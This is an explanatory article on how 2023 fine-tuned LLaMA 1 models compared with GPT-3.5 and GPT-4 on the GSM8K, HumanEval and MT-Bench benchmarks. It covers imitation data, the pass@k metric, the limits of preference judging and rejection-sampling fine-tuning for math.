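# Math, coding and agent performance of LLaMA 1 derivatives compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

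## The models, the tests and the starting scores

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta released to researchers on 24 February 2023. The four models have about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. (Some papers call the third size 30B.) Over the following year, many groups trained these models further, often on text generated by OpenAI's systems. The Vicuna Team (2023) roughly estimated that its chatbot, one of these derivatives, had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Training it cost about $300. That estimate doesn't establish whether such training also made LLaMA better at grade-school math, writing code and acting over many steps. Improvement in these skills is easier to assess, because a program can check most of the answers.

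Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the first family is now usually called LLaMA 1. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens of public text and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of a word, except that LLaMA splits every number into single digits, so 616 takes three tokens. The models' context, which has to hold both the prompt and the answer, is 2,048 tokens (*A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models*, 2024), or roughly 1,500 English words. This is plenty for a word problem, but an agent task that needs all the earlier turns kept in the context can run short of space.

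Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights (the trained parameters), licensing them for noncommercial use and granting access case by case, according to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). On 3 March, about a week after the first access requests, somebody posted the model as a torrent on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent the takedown requests described in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* after the files had spread.

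### Turning a base model into an assistant

LLaMA 1 is a base model, which means Meta trained it only to predict the next token of a text. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns appear on the web. Researchers therefore use few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before the new question (eight in an "8-shot" test) so that the model continues the pattern.

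Instruction tuning is a second round of training, on pairs of requests and good responses, after which the model does what a user asks without the examples. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, spell out the mechanics. The model still predicts the next token, but only the response counts towards the error. If Y is the set of tokens in the responses, training minimises

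L = −Σ log p(t_j | t_1, …, t_(j−1)), summed over the tokens t_j in Y.

So the model learns to produce answers, and no effort goes into learning to produce the user's side of the conversation.

In 2023, the cheap way to get those responses was to have a stronger model write them, and the result is called imitation data. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and outputs written by people. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 series, to generate more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the 7B LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. The Vicuna Team used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the site ShareGPT.

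Vicuna's 90% figure is weak evidence of its math and coding ability. It comes from 80 questions on which GPT-4 graded the answers, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. In the same post, the Vicuna Team says that GPT-4 is not very good at judging coding and math answers, and that Vicuna is poor at reasoning and mathematics.

A chain of thought, which matters particularly in math, is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. The steps can affect the answer because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what follows. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved 20.6% of their test problems when trained on worked solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer directly.

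### Which base model lies underneath

Many results that people credited to "LLaMA" in 2023 belong to Llama 2, and the difference is not a technicality. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained the new family on 2.0 trillion tokens and doubled the context. They also tested both generations before any tuning. On the average of two math benchmarks the 13B model went from 10.9 to 28.7. Anyone who compares a tuned Llama 2 13B with an untuned LLaMA 1 13B therefore hands the fine-tuners some 18 points that Meta earned in pretraining. (The jump is much smaller for the largest models, from 30.8 at 65B to 35.2 at 70B.)

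A model's name is a poor guide to whether it was built on LLaMA 1 or Llama 2. Vicuna was first built on LLaMA 1, but the long-context versions of Vicuna v1.5 that *M4LE* (2023) tested are tuned Llama 2 models. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolLLaMA, a model for calling web services, as a tuned "LLaMA" without a version number, while Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, list it under Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 1 to make Tülu, then added Llama 2 versions, called Tülu 1.1, to the later edition of the same paper. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, used only Llama 2 for Tülu 2.

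AIhub's *Koala* (2023) describes a 13B LLaMA tuned on web dialogue. The model's Hugging Face page offers only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, so running it requires the original weights. *WizardLM* (2023) appeared in April, three months before Llama 2. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced Guanaco in May, along with a method that made it possible to tune even the 65B model on a single graphics processor.

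| Model | Base model | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 1, 7B | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna, early versions | LLaMA 1, 7B and 13B | About 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations |
| Koala | LLaMA 1, 13B | Web dialogue, including ChatGPT conversations |
| WizardLM v1.0 | LLaMA 1 | Instructions that a language model rewrote to be harder |
| Guanaco | LLaMA 1, up to 65B | A small, high-quality instruction set |
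| Tülu | LLaMA 1, 7B to 65B | Human-written sets plus output from OpenAI models |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | About 125,000 shared conversations |
| WizardMath | Llama 2 | Math instructions |
| ToolLLaMA, later version | Llama 2, 7B | Calls to web services, generated with ChatGPT |
| Code Llama | Llama 2 | Code |

*WizardMath* (2023) gives its base model in the results, and *Code Llama* (2023) names Llama 2 as its base in the first sentence, so anything built on Code Llama has two models between it and LLaMA 1. When the base is unclear, a size of 33B or 65B suggests LLaMA 1, and 70B suggests Llama 2. Most tuning was done at 7B and 13B, sizes that both generations share, so the base of those models has to be looked up.

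### GSM8K, HumanEval and pass@k

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers, with about 1,000 held back for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She has 24 gallons left after selling the rest at $3.50 a gallon. How much did she earn?

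This morning's milk is 68 − 18 = 50 gallons, so the total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons, for 176 × $3.50 = $616.

Each of the four steps is easy, but all of them have to be right, and a model that writes its answer from left to right has no built-in way to go back and correct a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it solves only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of such problems. The score depends only on the final number, so a wrong argument that happens to reach 616 counts as correct. MATH, a companion benchmark, has 12,500 competition problems and is far harder.

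For code the standard test was HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand so that the solutions would not already be sitting in the training data. It has 164 problems. The model sees the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, usually with examples, and has to write the rest. One problem asks, in effect, for this:

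```python
def solution(lst):
    """Add up the odd numbers at even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) gives 12
    """
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions in the example hold 5 and 7. Both are odd, so the sum is 12. The last line is one of many correct answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues print another, generated by a model, that steps through the positions one by one. Because correct programs can differ this much, the benchmark runs each program against tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, instead of comparing it with a reference text. Their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had a 0.17 probability of passing the tests on this problem and a 0.9 probability on an easier one, adding 1 to every element of a list.

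Since models sample their output with some randomness, a single attempt is a noisy measure. The usual metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, one generates n programs for a problem (Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 200), counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized draws that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

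If c = 2 of n = 5 programs pass and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² from the pass rate of 2/5 gives 0.64, which is too low, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased in general. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. A model's pass@10 score can be far above its pass@1 score, so a HumanEval score is almost useless without its k.

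People who test models for dangerous capabilities care about these skills because attacks on computer systems consist largely of writing code and completing long tasks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement among the capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and both depend on programming. But GSM8K and HumanEval are only distant proxies for hazard, since solving harmless grade-school word problems and writing functions of a few lines are far from breaking into a defended network. A very low score is some evidence that a model could not run such an operation alone, but a high score is not evidence that it could.

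### Where LLaMA 1 started

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues tested the untuned models on all three benchmarks. The table compares their results with the scores in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) for OpenAI's closed models, which were available only through the company's service. All figures are percentages, based on one answer per problem.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (pass@1, 0-shot) |
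|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 11.0 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| LLaMA 1 13B | 17.8 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| LLaMA 1 33B | 35.6 | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 50.9 | 10.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1 (5-shot) | – | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 (5-shot, chain of thought) | – | 67.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest LLaMA model, 65B, scored within about six points of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K (grade-school math) but had less than half of GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval (code). Going from 33B to 65B added 15 points on GSM8K and only 2 on HumanEval, so size alone was not going to close the gap in code. The 13B model, the base for Vicuna and Koala, had roughly a third of GPT-3.5's score on both tests.

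The scores in the math column come from different test conditions. The LLaMA prompts probably held eight examples on GSM8K and four on MATH, the numbers *Llama 2* gives for averages that match the earlier scores. OpenAI used five examples on GSM8K, although the comparison table in *Llama 2* labels both OpenAI scores "8-shot". OpenAI specifies chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, so some of the 35 points between them may come from the prompt. OpenAI also mixed part of the GSM8K training set into GPT-4's pretraining data, and it advises reading the 92.0 as something between true few-shot performance and full tuning for the benchmark.

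The same model can score differently when different groups test it. Wang and colleagues measured the untuned 13B LLaMA at 14.5 on GSM8K, against Meta's 17.8. They report 28.6 on HumanEval, against Meta's 15.8, but their figure is pass@10.

This is why progress is best expressed as the share of the gap closed. That share is the tuned score minus the base score, divided by the GPT model's score minus the base score, with all three measured in the same setup. By the table's figures, a tuned 13B model that scored 40 on GSM8K would have closed (40 − 17.8) / (57.1 − 17.8), or 56%, of the gap to GPT-3.5, and 30% of the gap to GPT-4. These percentages are rough, though, because the scores come from two laboratories and two kinds of prompt.

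Small differences in HumanEval scores deserve little weight. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. If we treat the problems as a random sample of the similar ones that Chen, Tworek and colleagues might have written, a score near 24% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the 2-point difference between the 33B and 65B models could easily be noise.

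## What general instruction tuning did to math and coding scores

General instruction tuning trains a model on many kinds of requests, only some of which involve math or code. In the most thorough test of it on LLaMA 1, Wang and colleagues found that it raised GSM8K scores by 9 to 26 points, depending on the model's size, but HumanEval pass@10 by only 2.5 to 8.6 points. The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples, and some well-known datasets lowered both scores.

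### From conversations to training examples

Tuning a model on conversations requires turning each one into a single string of tokens. Wang and colleagues put one marker before each user message, another before each reply and a third at the end of each reply, which teaches the model when to stop. As in the formula given earlier, only the replies count towards the loss, but the model uses the user's messages as context when predicting the replies.

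As a result, two datasets with the same number of examples can provide very different amounts of training. In the version of ShareGPT that Wang and colleagues used, user messages average 71 tokens and replies 358, so about 83% of the text counts towards the loss. In their chain-of-thought dataset, user messages average 266 tokens and replies 53, so only about 17% does.

Conversations also have to fit into the context window. The Vicuna Team raised the maximum length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and divided longer conversations into segments. A segment can begin in the middle of an exchange, so the model may train on a correction to a program that isn't in the segment. Ivison and colleagues found that a 2,048-token limit would truncate 63,900 of the 326,154 examples in the Tülu 2 data. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 2,048 tokens for their smaller models but only 1,024 for the 33B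 and 65B ones.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

To find out which data helps with what, Wang and colleagues tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets for two epochs, then gave every model the same tests. For GSM8K, the prompt included eight problems with worked solutions, and the last number in the model's output counted as its answer. To save time, they used a random 200 of the 1,319 test problems, and they report that this gives similar results to the full set. For HumanEval, they measured both pass@1 and pass@10. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers to each of 805 open-ended instructions, one from the tuned model and one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

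| Tuning data for LLaMA 1 13B | Source of the responses | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval pass@1 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.5 | 28.6 | 16.2 | – |
| SuperNI | Existing language-task datasets | 4.0 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| CoT | Existing datasets with human-written reasoning | 40.0 | 23.7 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | Existing language-task datasets | 20.0 | 16.8 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
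| Dolly | People | 18.0 | 31.0 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 15.0 | 31.9 | 16.1 | 58.1 |
| Self-instruct | GPT-3 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 21.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 15.1 | 63.1 |
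| Baize | ChatGPT talking to itself | 10.0 | 28.7 | 15.1 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | 27.0 | 34.1 | 16.1 | 70.5 |

GSM8K scores ranged from 4.0 to 40.0, and HumanEval pass@10 scores from 12.5 to 36.6. Wang and colleagues write that most datasets lowered GSM8K scores. Eight of the twelve did at 7B, but at 13B six lowered them and six raised them. Several of the 13B differences are noise, such as Open Assistant's half-point gain and Code-Alpaca's one-point loss, because a score near 15% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gains from CoT and ShareGPT and the loss from SuperNI are too large to be noise.

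The two HumanEval columns disagree in an interesting way. Seven datasets raised pass@10, though Baize did so by only 0.1. Just one, Code-Alpaca, raised pass@1, and it is the only one of the twelve that consists of programming requests. So the typical general dataset didn't make the model's first program any more likely to work. It made at least one success in ten somewhat more likely. (Wang and colleagues sampled far more randomly for pass@10, at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.1, and perhaps tuning mainly kept the model on track under that much randomness.)

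### Why chain-of-thought data raised math

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the datasets that hurt GSM8K contain little or no worked reasoning, so a model tuned on them partly loses the ability to produce it. Their appendix has relevant results from a second GSM8K run, in which the prompts showed only final answers. Untuned LLaMA 13B scored 7.0 this way and 14.5 when the prompts included worked solutions, so writing out steps roughly doubled its score. After tuning on SuperNI, where responses average just 39 tokens, worked solutions in the prompt raised the score by only 1.5 points, from 2.5 to 4.0.

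The CoT dataset had the opposite effect. It raised the direct score by 5.5 points, from 7.0 to 12.5, and the score with written steps by 25.5 points. The model therefore mostly gained skill at solving problems in written steps. This is still useful, since users want the right answer however the model reaches it, but the model would lose most of the gain if it had to answer without writing those steps.

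Part of the 40.0 can be explained by training on GSM8K problems. The CoT dataset is a portion of a larger collection called FLAN v2. According to *Orca* (2023), this portion has 18 tasks, including math word problems, and Ivison and colleagues mention that it contains the GSM8K training set. The model had therefore practised on thousands of problems by the same writers and in the same format as the test problems. This was legitimate, because the test problems are separate and Cobbe and colleagues published the training set for this use. But the score measures how well LLaMA 13B does after some direct preparation for GSM8K, whereas the untuned model was given only eight examples.

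Later results for Llama 2 fit this explanation. For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues changed the data mix in several ways, including cutting the CoT examples from 100,000 to 50,000. The new mix was better on average, but GSM8K fell from 53.0 to 46.0 at 13B and from 37.0 to 34.0 at 7B. They think the cut in CoT examples is the likely reason. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes a similar pattern in classification, where Alpaca and Vicuna beat the original LLaMA on tasks that had more than one example in their tuning data.

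Still, practice on GSM8K can't explain all of the gains, because training on ShareGPT raised the 13B model's score from 14.5 to 27.0 without the CoT collection. ShareGPT's replies are long and often explanatory, which may have been enough to encourage step-by-step work. But the effect needed a capable base model, as the same data left the 7B model at 9.5, about where it had started.

### Tülu from 7B to 65B

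No single dataset was best at everything, so Wang and colleagues combined seven. Four have responses written by people or taken from existing datasets (Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant), and three have responses from OpenAI models (GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT). They called the LLaMA 1 models tuned on this mix Tülu.

The table gives scores before and after tuning and the share of the gap to ChatGPT that tuning closed. In this setup, ChatGPT scored 76.0 on GSM8K and 88.4 on HumanEval pass@10, and GPT-4 scored 92.5 and 94.1.

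| LLaMA 1 size | GSM8K, base → Tülu | Share of gap closed | HumanEval pass@10, base → Tülu | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.0 → 25.0 | 23% | 20.5 → 29.1 | 13% |
| 13B | 14.5 → 40.5 | 42% | 28.6 → 35.9 | 12% |
| 33B | 36.0 → 53.0 | 43% | 42.8 → 48.0 | 11% |
| 65B | 50.0 → 59.0 | 35% | 46.9 → 49.4 | 6% |

For the 65B model, the calculation for math is

(59.0 − 50.0) / (76.0 − 50.0) = 9.0 / 26.0 ≈ 35%,

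and for code it is

(49.4 − 46.9) / (88.4 − 46.9) = 2.5 / 41.5 ≈ 6%.

Measured against GPT-4, the same model closed 21% of the gap in math and 5% in code.

At every size, tuning improved math more than code. On GSM8K, it helped about as much as moving up one model size, with the tuned 13B model scoring 40.5 and the untuned 33B model 36.0. On HumanEval, the tuned 13B model still scored 7 points below the untuned 33B model.

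These percentages are imprecise. A 9-point difference on 200 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the 35% could easily be 15% or 55%. The error is smaller the more the two models fail on the same problems. Wang and colleagues also report two HumanEval scores for the 33B Tülu, 48.0 in the main results and 48.9 in the appendix, which would make its share 11% or 13%.

The 6% for code is a low estimate of what general tuning could do at 65B. Wang and colleagues also tuned the 65B model on ShareGPT alone. That model matched Tülu on GSM8K, at 59.0, and reached 56.2 on HumanEval pass@10, closing 22% of the gap. The two tuned models were closer on pass@1, where the base model scored 23.5, Tülu 29.2, the ShareGPT model 30.8 and ChatGPT 72.2. Tülu closed 12% of that gap and the ShareGPT model 15%. In these results, general tuning at 65B closed between 6% and 22% of the code gap, depending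 on the data and the metric.

The 1,024-token limit on training examples at 33B and 65B can't explain why Tülu gained so little, because the 65B model trained only on ShareGPT had the same limit and still gained 9.3 points on HumanEval pass@10. The limit must have cut much of the ShareGPT text, since an average example has 3.2 exchanges of about 430 tokens each, or nearly 1,400 tokens in all.

The comparison also depends on the version of GPT-3.5. Ivison and colleagues identify the ChatGPT in these comparisons as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version. It scored 76.0 on GSM8K and 72.2 on HumanEval pass@1, far above the 57.1 and 48.1 that OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 that month. Tülu 65B scored 59.0 on GSM8K, 17 points behind ChatGPT in the one setup that tested both, but comparing it with OpenAI's published 57.1 would suggest that an open model had overtaken GPT-3.5 at math. Wang and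 colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI's models had trained on the benchmarks, in which case the real gap would be smaller than it looks.

### Did imitation do any of this?

Two weeks before the Tülu paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, 2023) reached a much bleaker conclusion. The researchers tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B LLaMA on text from ChatGPT. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more of it would bring the models closer to ChatGPT.

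Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation data did not improve on the base model in automatic tests of general knowledge (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) or code (HumanEval). Adding more of the data didn't help, but using a larger base model did. In an earlier blind comparison of answers to 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers had judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

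The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model tuned on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untuned model's answers to be authoritative in tone, and 98% of the tuned model's.

Gudibande and colleagues didn't test the models on GSM8K or any other set of math word problems, so they had no direct evidence from such problems for their conclusion that imitation falls short in "problem solving". They also removed coding prompts from the human ratings because crowd workers can't reliably review code, so the 70% figure doesn't cover coding.

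In their reply to this study, Wang and colleagues agree that models trained on the existing datasets fall well short of ChatGPT, but they think imitation data can bring large improvements if it covers a wide enough range of skills. Gudibande and colleagues think that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset much closer in size to those used for pretraining, and that improving base models would be a better use of the effort.

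The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both groups tuned LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT conversations. Gudibande and colleagues don't say which k they used for pass@k on HumanEval, but if it was 1, the usual choice, then the other group got practically the same result, 16.2 before tuning and 16.1 after. The other group's pass@1 gains from ShareGPT alone came at 33B (from 22.0 to 28.1) and 65B, sizes that Gudibande and colleagues didn't train. Gudibande and colleagues also didn't measure GSM8K, where ShareGPT helped the 13B model.

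Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task did improve scores on that task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and tuned LLaMA 13B on them. The model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT's 31, whereas tuning it on the broad dataset had lowered its score to 15. Code-Alpaca did something similar for code on a smaller scale.

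In the Tülu experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained models on the four human-written datasets alone, which separates the effect of that data from the effect of imitating OpenAI models. At 13B, the human mix scored 38.5 on GSM8K and 25.0 on HumanEval pass@10. Adding the three datasets from OpenAI models raised the scores to 40.5 and 35.9. Imitation therefore added little to math once the CoT data was included, but it accounted for all of the improvement in coding, since the human data alone had lowered the coding score by 3.6 points. At 65B, adding the OpenAI data similarly made little difference on GSM8K (60.0 to 59.0) and raised HumanEval from 44.6 to 49.4.

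The quality of the teacher model also made some difference. GPT4-Alpaca was tuned on the same 52,000 requests as Alpaca, but with GPT-4's answers in place of text-davinci-003's. At 13B, this raised GSM8K from 9.5 to 16.5 and HumanEval pass@10 from 29.9 to 36.6. But the math gain mostly restored points lost in Alpaca's tuning, and HumanEval pass@1 changed by only half a point.

On this evidence, the title of the Berkeley paper is too strong for math and about right for code at 7B and 13B. Models learned skills that were common in their imitation data, such as writing short programs from Code-Alpaca, but improved little at skills that appeared only occasionally. Programming requests made up about 16% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries that Gudibande and colleagues read, and that wasn't enough to improve a 13B model's first attempt at a function.

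### Why preference ratings hid the gap

Tuning closed little of the gap in code, but many people came to believe in the spring of 2023 that open models had nearly caught up. This was largely because they compared models by asking a person or GPT-4 which of two answers was better, a method that gives very different results from running the code.

The Vicuna Team put an asterisk on its claim that Vicuna had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, and called the result that of a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". GPT-4 gave each answer up to 10 points, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693. A ratio of total points overstates the weaker model's relative quality, because even poor answers get several points. In a separate comparison with Vicuna, the untuned LLaMA 13B got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74% of its "quality". The scores also depended on which model Vicuna was compared with, since it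 got 694 points beside LLaMA and 638 beside ChatGPT for answering the same questions.

MT-Bench, a later test from the same group, allows a fairer calculation. It was introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, with answers graded out of 10 by GPT-4. The untuned LLaMA 13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-3.5 7.94, so tuning closed 71% of the gap to GPT-3.5 on this test. The LLaMA 13B that Wang and colleagues tuned on their copy of the ShareGPT data closed 20% of the gap on GSM8K and 9% on HumanEval pass@10.

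The AlpacaEval column in the earlier table shows that preference can be a poor measure of these skills. The CoT model had by far the best math score of the twelve but won only 6% of its comparisons. The 13B model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5%, while Tülu 65B won 61.8% despite scoring more than twice as high on GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues found that the average number of unique tokens in an answer predicts these win rates, with a correlation of 0.96 across their 13B models. They then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens, regardless of meaning. Its verdicts accounted for about 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates.

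A correlation that high leaves very little room for mathematical skill to affect the ranking. It doesn't show that GPT-4 based its judgments on word count, though, and Wang and colleagues don't believe it did. Datasets with long, varied replies may also teach models to give better ones. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of padding by adding a reworded copy of the list to each of 23 answers that contained one. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only 2 cases, while GPT-3.5 preferred it in 21.

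Breaking the ratings down by subject brings the gap back into view. Here are the average win rates against the other models for three of MT-Bench's eight categories:

| Model | Math | Coding | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.1% | 56.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.8% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 18.0% | 36.9% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 1 13B | 7.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% |

Vicuna was 6 points behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities, 18 behind in coding and 46 behind in math. Math and coding are only two of the eight categories averaged into an overall score. The largest LLaMA 1 chatbots came closer to GPT-3.5 overall. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives overall scores of 7.12 for Vicuna-33B and 7.94 for GPT-3.5, and lists coding and math among the areas where Vicuna-13B lagged most.

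Some of the increase in Vicuna's coding win rate, from 2.1% for its base model to 36.9%, reflects better usability rather than better programming. On HumanEval a base model only has to continue a function, but in a chat the untuned LLaMA often fails to address the request. Tuning let users access coding ability the model already had, which is useful but doesn't narrow the gap in ability with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

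Even within the math category, a preference judge can rate wrong answers too highly. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers to ten math questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it accepted a wrong answer as correct, though it could often solve the problem when asked separately. For example, GPT-4 correctly found on its own that 19 integers (−14 to 4) satisfy |x + 5| < 10. When judging an answer of 20, however, it repeated the mistake and chose that answer as the winner, even though the prompt had told it to solve the problem first. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures from 14 to 3.

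Human judges alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because preference is a poor guide to whether a calculation is right. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's choices agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, so GPT-4 measured human preference about as well as people do.

Tuning on a few thousand conversations can earn almost the same score from the MT-Bench judge as tuning on a much larger set, but it improves knowledge less. Zheng and colleagues tuned a 7B LLaMA on 3,000 selected conversations and got 5.95 on MT-Bench. With the full set, which has 77 times as many tokens, they got 6.00. On MMLU, a knowledge test, the small set raised the model's score from 35.2 to 37.3, while the full set raised it to 47.1.

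Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which they prefer, can help. Wang and colleagues had 18 researchers and students judge both for answers to 332 instructions, counting an answer as acceptable if it met the request without significant errors or repetition. In GPT-4's comparisons, the 7B Tülu had a higher win rate (48.6%) than the 65B model tuned only on human data (43.4%), but the human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often.

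## Fine-tuning LLaMA 1 for math

Fine-tuning on grade-school math raised the smallest LLaMA 1 model's GSM8K score from 11.0% to 49.3%, close to the untuned 65B model's 50.9%, according to *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The 65B model improved much less, to 59.7%. None of the training examples came from an OpenAI model, so imitating one can't explain the gains.

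### Tuning on the training set

GSM8K includes 7,473 training problems with worked solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained each LLaMA 1 model on them for three epochs and tested it on the 1,319 test problems. The prompts contained eight examples for the untuned models and none for the tuned ones. The two right-hand columns of the table show results when the training data also included solutions written by the tuned models, a method explained below.

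| LLaMA 1 size | Untuned | Tuned on the training set | Plus the model's own solutions | Plus several models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| 65B | 50.9 | 59.3 | – | 59.7 |

Plain fine-tuning on the GSM8K training set added about 25 points at 7B and 13B, 19 at 33B and only 8 at 65B. Yuan and colleagues think the stronger models gained less from the examples because they had already learned more of this reasoning in pretraining. The fine-tuned 65B model scored almost the same as Tülu (59.0), whose training data also included the GSM8K training set.

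Yuan and colleagues also tuned the models on fractions of the training set. Between an eighth of the set and all of it, each doubling of the data added about 6 points to the 7B model's score and 4.4 to the 65B model's. A 65B model tuned on only a thirty-second of the set, about 230 problems, scored 28.9, which was 22 points worse than the untuned model with eight examples in its prompt. Tuning on a quarter of the set raised the score only to 50.4.

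If the 65B model kept gaining the same amount from each doubling of its training problems, it would need more than seven further doublings, or about 1.2 million problems, to reach GPT-4's 92.0. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that paying people to write more problems wasn't a practical way to catch up.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

It is much easier to solve an existing problem in a new way than to invent a good new problem. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the tuned models write more solutions to the problems they already had. The method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, has five steps:

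1. Tune the base model on the training set, as above.
2. Use the tuned model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness (a temperature of 0.7) that they differ.
3. Discard every solution that has a wrong final answer or a calculation that Python finds to be wrong.
4. List the equations in each remaining solution, and keep only one solution for each distinct list.
5. Add these solutions to the original training set and tune the base model again, starting from its original weights.

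In one training problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. One solution computes 12 / 60 = 0.2 dollars a minute and then 50 × 0.2 = 10. Another converts the time to 0.8333 hours and multiplies by 12, and a third computes 12 × 50 / 60 in a single step. The algorithm keeps all three because their equations differ. If two solutions use the same equations but different wording, it keeps the one whose text differs more from the other solutions.

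The filter does not check whether a solution's reasoning makes sense. Yuan and colleagues print three accepted solutions to a problem about a German class. The class has 8 students, 8 more become interested, a quarter of those 8 drop out and 2 more people leave, so 12 remain. One accepted solution takes a quarter of all 16 instead and gets 10. Several steps later, it adds an unexplained 10 to a total of 66 and reaches the correct answer, 76, by chance. The model is then trained on this solution.

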